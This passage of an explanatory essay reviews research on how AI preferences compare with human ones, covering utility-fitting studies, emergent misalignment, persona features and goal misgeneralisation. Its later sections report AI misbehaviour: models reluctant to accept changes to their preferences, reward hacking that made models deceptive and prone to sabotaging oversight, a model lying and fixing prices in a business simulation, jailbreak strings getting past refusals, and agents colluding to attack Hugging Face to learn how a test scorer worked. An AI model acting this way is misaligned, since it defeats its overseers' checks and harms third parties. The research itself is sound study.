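If the trouble is optimisation pressure, designers can also reduce it. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilisers for this purpose. Her example in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) is a machine that is told to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound shows what a quantiliser can guarantee. Suppose the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward and its scores follow a bell curve, while its errors may be of any kind. For a single choice from the top share $q$ of options, $\chi^2 = 1/q - 1$, which gives these figures in standard deviations:

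| The machine picks at random from | Expected proxy gain | True gain in the worst case is at least |
|---|---|---|
| the top 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| the top 20% | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| the top 10% | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| the top 5% | 2.06 | 0.18 |
| the top 1% | 2.67 | −1.86 |

With this proxy, drawing from the top 10% is certain to beat a random pick on average, wherever the errors fall. Drawing from the top 1% might do even better or might do serious harm, and the designer can't tell which from the correlation alone. A moderately accurate model of human preferences can therefore be safe to use, but only if the designer doesn't select too strongly for high scores.

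In their 2026 paper, Marklund and colleagues prove a related result they call Goldilocks' Law. If some of the agent's default policies are better than others, even a tiny amount of information about people's preferences can improve on the starting point, provided the optimisation is weak enough. Designers can't work out from the theorem how weak the optimisation must be, but Aouad and colleagues' formula is a step towards an answer for chatbots.

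Limits also make a machine less likely to find a cure that no doctor has thought of, because they keep it close to familiar behaviour. They are harder to enforce on agents that make many decisions in a row. A quantiliser that draws from the top half of its options at most doubles the probability of any one action, but over 30 decisions it can make a particular sequence of actions about a billion times more likely. The designer could apply the limit to whole plans instead, but would then need a supply of ordinary plans that are mostly safe.

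## Measurements of what AI models prefer, compared with what people prefer

How tightly people need to limit a machine depends partly on how far its preferences are from theirs. The independence claim is that machine and human preferences are largely uncorrelated. Researchers can test this on existing language models by having a model choose between many pairs of outcomes, inferring a ranking from its choices, and comparing that ranking with a human one. They have become fairly good at inferring the rankings, but hardly anyone has compared them with human rankings of the same outcomes.

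### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers A and B. They asked each question ten times in each order, because models sometimes favour a letter regardless of which outcome it stands for.

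They then gave each outcome $x$ an average score $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$, and adjusted these numbers until they matched the model's choices as closely as possible. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divided the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The model should then pick $x$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, the share of a bell curve that lies below the point $z$ standard deviations above the average. Like the noisy-choice formula for people, this assumes that close choices are less predictable than easy ones.

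Take three outcomes: global poverty falls by 10%, someone discovers a new species in the Amazon, and the model receives a kayak. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the square root equal 1 for every pair, and suppose the model chooses as follows:

| Pair | The model's choices | Gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Less poverty or a new species | Less poverty 17 times out of 20 | 1.04 |
| A new species or a kayak | A new species 14 times out of 20 | 0.52 |

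If the kayak scores 0, the new species scores 0.52 and the fall in poverty 1.56. The formula predicts that the model will choose the fall in poverty over the kayak 94% of the time. If it does, one set of scores describes all its choices. If it usually chooses the kayak instead, its preferences are circular and no set of scores fits them well.

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, but about 9,000 are enough to fit the scores. The researchers test the fit on pairs they left out.

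### Coherent models that resemble one another

Mazeika and his co-authors tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones. The fitted scores predicted GPT-4o's choices on the left-out pairs 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. Random choices would make a quarter of all sets of three outcomes circular, but for the largest models fewer than 1% were.

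Mazeika and colleagues conclude that values have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense. They trained simple predictors that could predict a large model's scores from its internal activity. But a network that had only learned how much people like each outcome would contain such numbers too. A chatbot also has no obvious reason to want a kayak, unless it absorbed the preference from human writing. Coherence is no evidence for or against independence from human preferences, since a machine that wanted only paperclips would also be coherent.

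Models that did better on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, gave the 500 outcomes scores more like each other's, even when the models came from different companies. Chance would not produce this, because two unrelated rankings of 500 outcomes rarely have a correlation above 0.1. The researchers suspect that the cause is overlap in the models' training text.

The models' agreement with each other doesn't show that they resemble people. Suppose each model's scores are human scores plus errors unrelated to any other model's errors. Two models whose scores correlate at 0.81 would then each correlate at 0.9 with people. But if the models share their errors, they could correlate at 0.81 with each other and at zero with people. The convergence is therefore evidence against each model's preferences being a separate random draw, but it doesn't show what the models are converging on.

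### Trade-offs between lives

The results that attracted the most criticism concern how many lives of one kind a model would give up for another. For each group $X$, the researchers fitted the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X\ln N + b_X$$

to the scores for different numbers $N$ of people saved. If two groups have the same $a$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{\Delta b/a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the gap between their values of $b$. With $a = 1$ and a gap of 2.3, one life in the first group is worth ten in the second.

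GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and that about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist's. The model also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI systems above that of some humans. When asked directly, the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

Almost everyone would find these trade-offs objectionable in a system that made medical or military decisions. They are weaker evidence that machine preferences are independent of human ones, because many people also care more about some groups than others, and nobody asked people the same questions. A model could agree with us about nearly everything and still have a few prejudices like these.

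The formula also makes exchange rates sensitive to small changes in a model's scores when $a$ is small, meaning the model isn't very sensitive to numbers. With $a = 0.5$, raising one group's score by 0.45 multiplies the rate by about 2.5. In the simplified setting of the kayak example, the same change would mean that an option chosen 10 times out of 20 was chosen only about 13 times out of 20.

Larger models tended to be more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, as most people would want. They were also less willing to accept changes to their own preferences, and the bigger the change, the less willing they were. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes. People generally don't want their values rewritten either, but we might not want a machine to share that preference.

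### A simulated citizens' assembly

In the same work, the researchers tried to move a model's preferences towards those of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of people who deliberate on public questions. To simulate the assembly, they took profiles from American census data, assigned each a party at random, and had Llama 3.3 70B answer as those citizens, with six votes per question. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the votes.

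Before training, the smaller model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of test questions. Afterwards it agreed on 90.6%. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $r$, they order a random pair the same way with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

so these figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.67 and 0.96. The first number is striking, because it would mean that a model's preferences were already far from independent of the assembly's before anyone tried to align them.

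But no humans took part in the exercise. The smaller model may have agreed with the larger one partly because both are Llama models, and Mazeika and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept for this reason. It is better evidence that training can change a model's stated preferences. Even as a test of that, it was fairly easy, because each of the 373 outcomes appeared in about 55 training questions on average. The researchers seem to have tested the model on new pairings of familiar outcomes, not on new outcomes.

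### When the model can decline to choose

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that GPT-4o ranked nationalities because it was forced to choose between them. A person forced to choose between saving ten Nigerians and ten Italians will name one group even if they have no preference. The researchers repeated the comparisons for 11 countries, once on a four-point scale that forced the model to lean one way and once on a five-point scale with a neutral option. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on the four-point scale, but it chose "No preference" every time on the five-point scale.

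This is a serious objection to the claim that GPT-4o has a deep bias between nationalities, but it doesn't fully explain the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that models without a preference often pick the same letter whichever option it labels, which averages out to 50–50 when the options are swapped. An indifferent model should therefore have shown no ranking under forced choice either, but Khan and her co-authors, who also presented each pair in both orders, still found one.

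GPT-4o probably has a weak tendency to favour some nationalities and a much stronger tendency to call all lives equal when it can. Developers have good reason to train a model to say that lives are equal, so the neutral answers may only reflect that training. Which tendency matters depends on the use, because a chatbot can nearly always stay neutral but a program that allocates scarce ambulances has to choose between people.

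Khan and colleagues found that trivial changes affected other answers too. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the order of the answer options, or had the models reply with a number instead of the full text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, models compared job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Many of the ratings changed when the researchers asked for a reason before the rating.

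Mazeika and colleagues had checked for such effects and found little sign of them. GPT-4o's scores hardly changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed them within a long piece of software engineering work. The two sets of results are compatible, because a ranking of 500 very different outcomes can be stable even if answers about closely matched options are not.

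### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave models the same choices either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In their test with 50 outcomes, the broad order of categories survived these changes, but rankings within a category varied substantially. The exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn a rate of ten lives to one into about four to one or 25 to one, so we shouldn't take the exact figures for GPT-4o literally, though the direction could still be right.

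They also had the models compare 15 countries on qualities such as beauty, culture and democracy. Changing the task affected the rankings far more than rewording did. All five models leaned more towards poorer countries in the video scripts than in the bare questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, and the smallest model was the least sensitive. As models improve, their preferences may therefore become more coherent within one context but differ more between contexts.

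Some of this is probably good writing. A journalist who writes a video script for one audience and a news article for another will also choose different examples, and we wouldn't conclude that she has no preferences. But a model in use is always doing some task, so a company that has measured its preferences with questions outside any task knows little about its detailed preferences at work.

Developers have begun to run similar tests. Trhlik and colleagues cite one from a recent Anthropic system card, a company's description of a new model and its safety tests. In that test, the model's choices between pairs of options shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. The test covered only one family of models and a narrow scenario about the model's own welfare, so it supports the warning about context more than any conclusion about how human-like the preferences are.

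### Comparisons with human rankings

Nobody seems to have asked people to rank the 500 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, although this would be the most direct test of whether machine preferences are independent of human ones and would not cost much. The closest existing studies compare people and models on narrower questions.

*UtilityBench* (2026) compares human and language-model judgments of how bad the consequences of different errors are. Twenty-five people judged 1,500 cases by picking the best and worst from small sets, and language models judged the same cases. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.71. If the underlying scores follow a bell curve, people and models would put about 76% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

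This is good evidence that models can judge severity much as people do, but only indirect evidence about what the models prefer. The figure also measures agreement between a combined human ranking and a combined machine ranking, and it rose as the researchers combined more judgments. Averaging removes individual quirks, so one model and one person would probably agree less.

A smaller comparison was less reassuring. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), 25 people read about what two individuals had done and judged which was morally better. Five of the questions compared someone who had done one very good thing and one slightly bad thing with someone who had done two moderately good things. On these questions, people agreed with the average verdict of ten models about as often as they would have by chance.

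These questions have no obvious answer, and with 125 judgments the study could easily have missed modest agreement. Still, the two studies fit a plausible pattern in which models and people agree on how serious most things are but weigh good and bad acts differently when the two are nearly balanced.

### Whether stated preferences guide behaviour

A person who says she cares about animals but never does anything for them probably cares less than she claims. Models can likewise rank outcomes on a questionnaire without doing anything to bring them about, so *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly.

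Researchers first fitted preference scores for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, on religions, animal species, countries and policies. The scores predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the coherence Mazeika found also holds in newer models. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

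| What the researchers compared | How often the first version won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome against a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| A plea to do well against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome against none | 40.5% |

The plea shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could detect it, but the models' own preferences made no reliable difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices on a questionnaire aren't evidence that a preference motivates a model elsewhere. If so, GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives may have little effect on what it does in most tasks, and a high correlation between its ranking and a human one would also be poor evidence of how it behaves in them.

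However, models wrote worse entries when winning would have funded something harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. An outcome can therefore affect how well a model works, at least when developers train models to avoid it. The preferred and dispreferred outcomes differed much less, since three of the four categories were about saving lives and differed only in whose lives were saved. A professional translator might not work harder for one charity than for another either.

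Some evidence does link models' preferences to their behavior. Slama and colleagues, whom Zhou and Ackerman cite, found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, though the effects on the quality of their work were mixed or absent. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, but they only stated these choices and did not act on them.

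Models' stated preferences may differ most from their choices when being generous means giving something up. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to one-off questions about dividing benefits with their choices in strategic games. In the one-off questions, models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment than their play in the games implied. Comparing models with people on the questions alone would therefore overstate how considerate the models are in play. Part of the difference could come from poor strategy, since a model that misjudges a game may make a selfish-looking move by mistake.

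### Values in real conversations

Researchers can also avoid artificial questions by studying what models say to ordinary users. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values that language models express in real conversations and arranged them in a hierarchy. This approach captures the contexts that matter in practice, without forcing the model to choose between unrelated options.

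The rate at which a model supports its users' values is a poor measure of how well it agrees with people. Suppose that 95% of users want something nearly everyone approves of, such as a clear letter or a correct program. Any model that does its job will support them, whatever else it would prefer. In the other 5% of conversations, which are more informative, refusing to support a user's values can be a sign of agreement with people in general. For example, almost everyone would agree with a model that won't help a user defraud his grandmother.

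Conversations also show models at their best, because companies train them to be helpful, honest and polite in that setting. Finding those values there confirms that the training worked there. Ordinary conversations don't test Yudkowsky's worry, which is about what a system would do with great power.

### Which outcomes, and whose preferences

The choice of outcomes can produce almost any correlation. Suppose a list contains 50 good outcomes and 50 disasters. People and a machine both score the good ones around 1 and the disasters around −1, but within each group their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation over the whole list is

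$$r = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5^2} = 0.8$$

although the machine's ranking of the good outcomes has nothing to do with people's. A similar thing could happen with the 500 outcomes, since nearly any mind that learned from human writing would put an asteroid impact below a pet parrot. A study should therefore report the correlation within each category as well as over the whole list. Even then, a high figure is compatible with a disastrous first choice, as the 100-outcome machine showed.

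The same description can also mean different things to different judges. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model which believed cancer had already been cured might give a low score to the news of a cure. A person and a model could therefore rank outcomes differently because their beliefs about the world differ, even if they have the same preferences.

People's preferences differ, so there is no single human ranking for a machine to match. When a language model simulated American politicians, the scores of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. A model that matched the simulated Sanders perfectly would look almost independent of human preferences if the simulated Trump were the standard. These scores reflect the model's impressions of the politicians, not their own answers,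 but real people who disagree strongly would create the same problem.

The natural yardstick for how well a model matches people is how well people agree with each other. Khan and colleagues used it when they told models to answer survey questions as people from one of 15 countries would. With a standard prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. When the researchers optimised the prompt on examples, the ratio fell to 1.94. They infer that people from any other country are a better guide to a country's views than a language model is.

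This inference is fair for the standard prompt but doubtful for the optimised one, because the survey data describe whole countries, and national averages are much closer together than individuals are. For example, two countries' averages might typically differ by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a person typically differs from their own country's average by 0.3. That person would be about 2.2 times as far from the other country's average as the two averages are from each other. A model with a ratio of 1.94 would then be no further from a country's average than a typical person from another country. The drop from 6.14 to 1.94 also suggests that much of the original distance came from the prompt.

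Averages can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose the scores of two random people have a correlation of 0.4, and a single set of shared preferences accounts for all of it. One person's scores will then have a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.4}$, or 0.63, with the average of a large crowd. A model that reached 0.63 against that average would be as close to people in general as a typical person is. At 0.2 it would be an outlier, but its preferences still wouldn't be independent of human ones.

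## Training experiments and incidents that show where a model's preferences come from

Training experiments can help show how a model's preferences came to differ from people's, because researchers control what the model learns from and can change one thing at a time. Comparing the preferences alone doesn't show this. If training gives a model more or less random goals, its departures from human preferences should follow no pattern. A pattern that people recognise would be evidence against independence, even if the model's preferences were terrible.

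### An agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still played well but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

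The wrong goal was perfectly correlated with the right one during training, since every run that reached the end also collected the coin. In new levels the correlation was weaker but did not disappear, because the coin was often on the way to the end. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small difference came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

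Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a game that rewards opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent collected every key before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It had learned to value collecting keys, which was only a means of opening chests.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Counting all the rules that fit those levels would not have predicted this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins placed anywhere. Such a small change isn't always enough. In a maze where the cheese was originally always in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread it over quite a large area before the agent stopped using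 the corner as a guide.

These small networks had never seen human writing, so we can't infer from them whether language models pick up human-like preferences. The researchers also knew which coincidence to remove. A more capable system might learn from a coincidence that nobody has noticed, or one that is hard to remove, such as the fact that people could always switch it off during training.

### From insecure code to general malice

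In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security hole. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, and argued for enslaving humans. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in control experiments where the examples contained secure code or the requests presented the insecure code as educational. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the change, and it also mattered whether the user had a good reason to want it.

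Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the experiment with four open models and subtly harmful advice in three fields. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another model grade the answers. These are the percentages of answers that were coherent but misaligned:

| Model | After harmful medical advice | After harmful legal advice | After harmful security advice |
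|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9 | 23.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 |

When the same models trained on good advice in the same fields, the rate never exceeded 0.42%, or one answer in 240.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A model with random preferences might instead make odd but harmless suggestions. To be so consistently objectionable, a model needs a good idea of what people object to. If these answers reflect preferences, those preferences are negatively correlated with human ones on such questions, rather than uncorrelated.

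However, the tests were better at detecting malice than strangeness. Wang and colleagues defined misalignment as an intent to harm or control people, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so an odd but harmless preference would not have counted. They also replaced incoherent answers with new ones. Even the worst model in the table gave coherent answers that passed the test about 60% of the time, so the training had not replaced its old behaviour with a single new goal.

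### Features for villains and sarcasm

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This tool breaks a network's internal activity into many features, each tending to respond to a particular kind of text. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They then amplified each one in the ordinary GPT-4o and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

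The strongest of the ten features responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Amplifying the toxic persona feature made the ordinary model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers selected the features by their effects before interpreting them, so they had little opportunity to favour ones that looked familiar.

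The same team also trained a reasoning model by rewarding it for bad answers. This reinforcement learning gave the model only a number for each answer and no examples to copy, yet the misalignment again spread to unrelated questions. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

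Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. In Gemma 3 27B, amplifying a feature that responds to requests for an "evil" assistant made 62% of answers misaligned, a higher share than in any of their training runs. Unlike Wang's team, they chose candidate features partly by reading feature descriptions, which could have biased the search towards familiar characters. As a check, they amplified randomly chosen features whose activity had also shifted, and these almost never caused misalignment.

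Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it in GPT-4o by training it on fewer than 200 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. That is reassuring about this fault, but preferences that brief training can create and remove may be a poor guide to the ones a model acquires over months of training.

Wang and colleagues also studied a more realistic fault, reward hacking on real coding problems. Models that learned to cheat scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that emergent misalignment can arise from reinforcement learning with a badly specified reward. The harm therefore doesn't require a deliberately bad dataset, although how far it spreads seems to depend on the setup.

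### Training as the selection of a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general explanation. Language models first learn to predict text, and doing this well requires simulating the people and characters in it. For example, if David and Linda want the same promotion in a story, predicting what he does when she asks him for a reference requires some idea of his ambitions. Later training selects and refines one character, the assistant. On this account, each training example makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give the response in that example.

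In its strictest form, the account treats training as updating probabilities on evidence. Suppose a model starts out almost certain that the assistant is a careful programmer, who leaves a security hole in one program out of ten. A careless programmer and a malicious one would each do so in nine out of ten. Seeing only insecure programs changes the probabilities as follows:

| Insecure programs seen | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
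|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 23.1% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 77.6% | 19.4% |
| A large number | about 0% | 80% | 20% |

If the user asks for insecure code to use in a class, all three programmers would write it, so the examples don't change the probabilities. This would explain the result of Betley and colleagues' educational control. It might also explain why a model gives malicious answers only some of the time, since the code fits both malice and carelessness. Marks and colleagues consider this strict form somewhat too strong for the evidence.

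The account also covers cases that don't involve malice. Training a model to use archaic bird names led it to give the number of US states as 38, as a nineteenth-century writer might. In another test, Anthropic's researchers began a response for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about hiding its secret goal. The model continued the response and gave the goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had encouraged this goal, and think it came from well-known stories about AI.

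If the account is right, a model's preferences resemble those of a human character much more than a random pick from all possible goals. This is only partly reassuring, because human writing contains plenty of villains. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes human-like behaviour as the default result of training, but human-like behaviour can be bad. When the company had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated business and maximise its profits, the model fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations, as some human managers do.

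Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features behind misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. The villain stories alone therefore weren't enough, and the format or the machine-written style must have contributed. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which including more descriptions of badly behaved AI in the original training text made the resulting assistant worse. The two results are compatible because that study changed an earlier stage of training and used text specifically about AI.

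People may also notice that a model has changed but fail to recognise the cause in its training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1, misaligned by training on insecure code, wrote sequences of numbers. Training on these sequences could still cause misalignment, even after numbers with bad associations, such as 666, were removed. A developer who inspected the remaining sequences would have no obvious reason to expect this.

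Marks and colleagues discuss mistakes that no human character would be likely to make, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They attribute these to the model's limited ability, much as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water might have a scientist character get it wrong. This is a reasonable explanation of each mistake, but an account is hard to refute if human-like behaviour counts as support for it and inhuman behaviour is put down to limited ability. They do acknowledge that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character would count against their account.

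Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user is about to toss a coin. Heads means the model gets a task it likes, a simple probability problem, and tails means it gets one it dislikes, planning to poison a city's water. Asked to continue the user's message, the model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. It consistently favoured the task it liked across many versions of the test, while the same model before its assistant training was usually close to even. The assistant's preferences had influenced text written as the user. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles whether the model has goals outside the assistant character, and the preference the experiment revealed is one that most people share.

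More capable systems may fit the account less well. Some networks have learned chess and Go from scratch, without any human examples, so their pursuit of victory can't have come from a human character. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer reinforcement learning will give language models more opportunity to develop goals this way. Their impression, not based on a measurement, is that the account did not become less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

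### Whether odd behaviour reveals alien aims

Yudkowsky and Soares instead argue, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that strange behaviour in extreme cases is evidence that a model is pursuing something other than what its designers intended. They expect this to matter more as machines become more capable, because a superintelligent machine would constantly have options that never came up in training, just as people invented ice cream, which didn't exist when human tastes evolved.

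*What Values May an AI Learn?* describes how training could produce the wrong aim, using a hypothetical chatbot that learns to predict which answers people will reward. People usually reward honest answers, but they more reliably reward answers that match what they already believe, and "match the user's beliefs" is about as simple a rule as "answer honestly". If the user is right about 95 of 100 questions, an honest model is rewarded 95 times and a model that repeats the user's beliefs is rewarded 100 times, so training favours the model that repeats the user's beliefs.

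The rule it learns is wrong but far from random, since it agrees with honesty on 95 questions out of 100. The two rules would agree less often if the machine came to know much more than the user, and only half the time on difficult questions where the user is right half the time. This supports the version of the independence claim in which machine and human preferences match in ordinary cases and diverge in new ones.

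The essay's chatbot learns what to value from scratch, as the coin-collecting agent did. The essay grants that today's language models start from human reasoning, and that this probably does much to make them mostly nice. But it raises the concern that further reinforcement learning will gradually erode this advantage, and may replace it with a messy collection of patterns that no human concept describes.

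Researchers have used automated searches to find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests, and the two sides can interpret this differently. Marks and colleagues compare it to getting a character drunk, and think the strings exploit bugs in the simulation. Someone on the other side could say that the model's aim was never quite to refuse to do harm. The compliance doesn't reveal an alien goal, because the model is doing what the user asked, but it does show that a determined search can get past a model's refusals.

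Carlsmith thinks people should judge how human-like a machine is by its overall behaviour, since human behaviour also comes from a tangle of mechanisms. But Apollo Research and OpenAI published models' written reasoning from a study of scheming, and reading it gave him a rather creepy impression of a strange mind. He finds it plausible that more powerful systems will be at least as strange.

A decisive experiment is hard to design because researchers can't safely give a model a real opportunity to seize power. *What Values May an AI Learn?* calls the move from safe situations to dangerous ones the "distributional leap". Good behaviour in safe situations is evidence about behaviour in dangerous ones, but the strength of that evidence depends on how similar the situations are.

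### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

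Many of the agents had an impossible task, because an estimated 30–40% of the programs in the test can't be broken into in the way the instructions require. The agents soon found a way to produce correct answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their methods. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. In a separate summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents cited this motive most often in their written reasoning, and that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

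This resembles the coin experiment. A passing score normally goes with a properly completed task, but an impossible task cannot be completed properly, and these agents pursued the score. Unlike the game-playing agent, they recognised the difference between the score and the task. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside the rules but joined in anyway, so the problem was not a failure to predict what people would want.

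The agents also readily helped one another, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that agents pressured each other to make these sacrifices in a very human way. But a researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate, so the apparent altruism may have been a result of that training. Some agents may also have treated other agents' requests as instructions.

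A recognisable motive doesn't make such behaviour safe. Compared with the known cheating of six months earlier, the incident feels to Cotra more than halfway to a full AI takeover. One reader of her essay wondered whether the agents were just trying very hard to complete the task. Both could be right, because a machine that will attack a company for a better test score is dangerous whether or not it has a larger goal.

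One incident can't establish what training generally does to a model's goals. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single unreleased research model, which the investigators couldn't question. They studied only agents that had used the message board. Of the 533 that were active there during the main part of the attack, over 90% joined in, but other agents might have responded differently to the same invitation. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, though that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about.

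The agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions that matter most here: how the behaviour arose during training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Researchers could begin to answer them by running the same model in a sealed simulation, with and without a scorer. Agents that attacked only for the score should stop once they know nobody is scoring them, so continued attacks would show that the score was not their whole motive.
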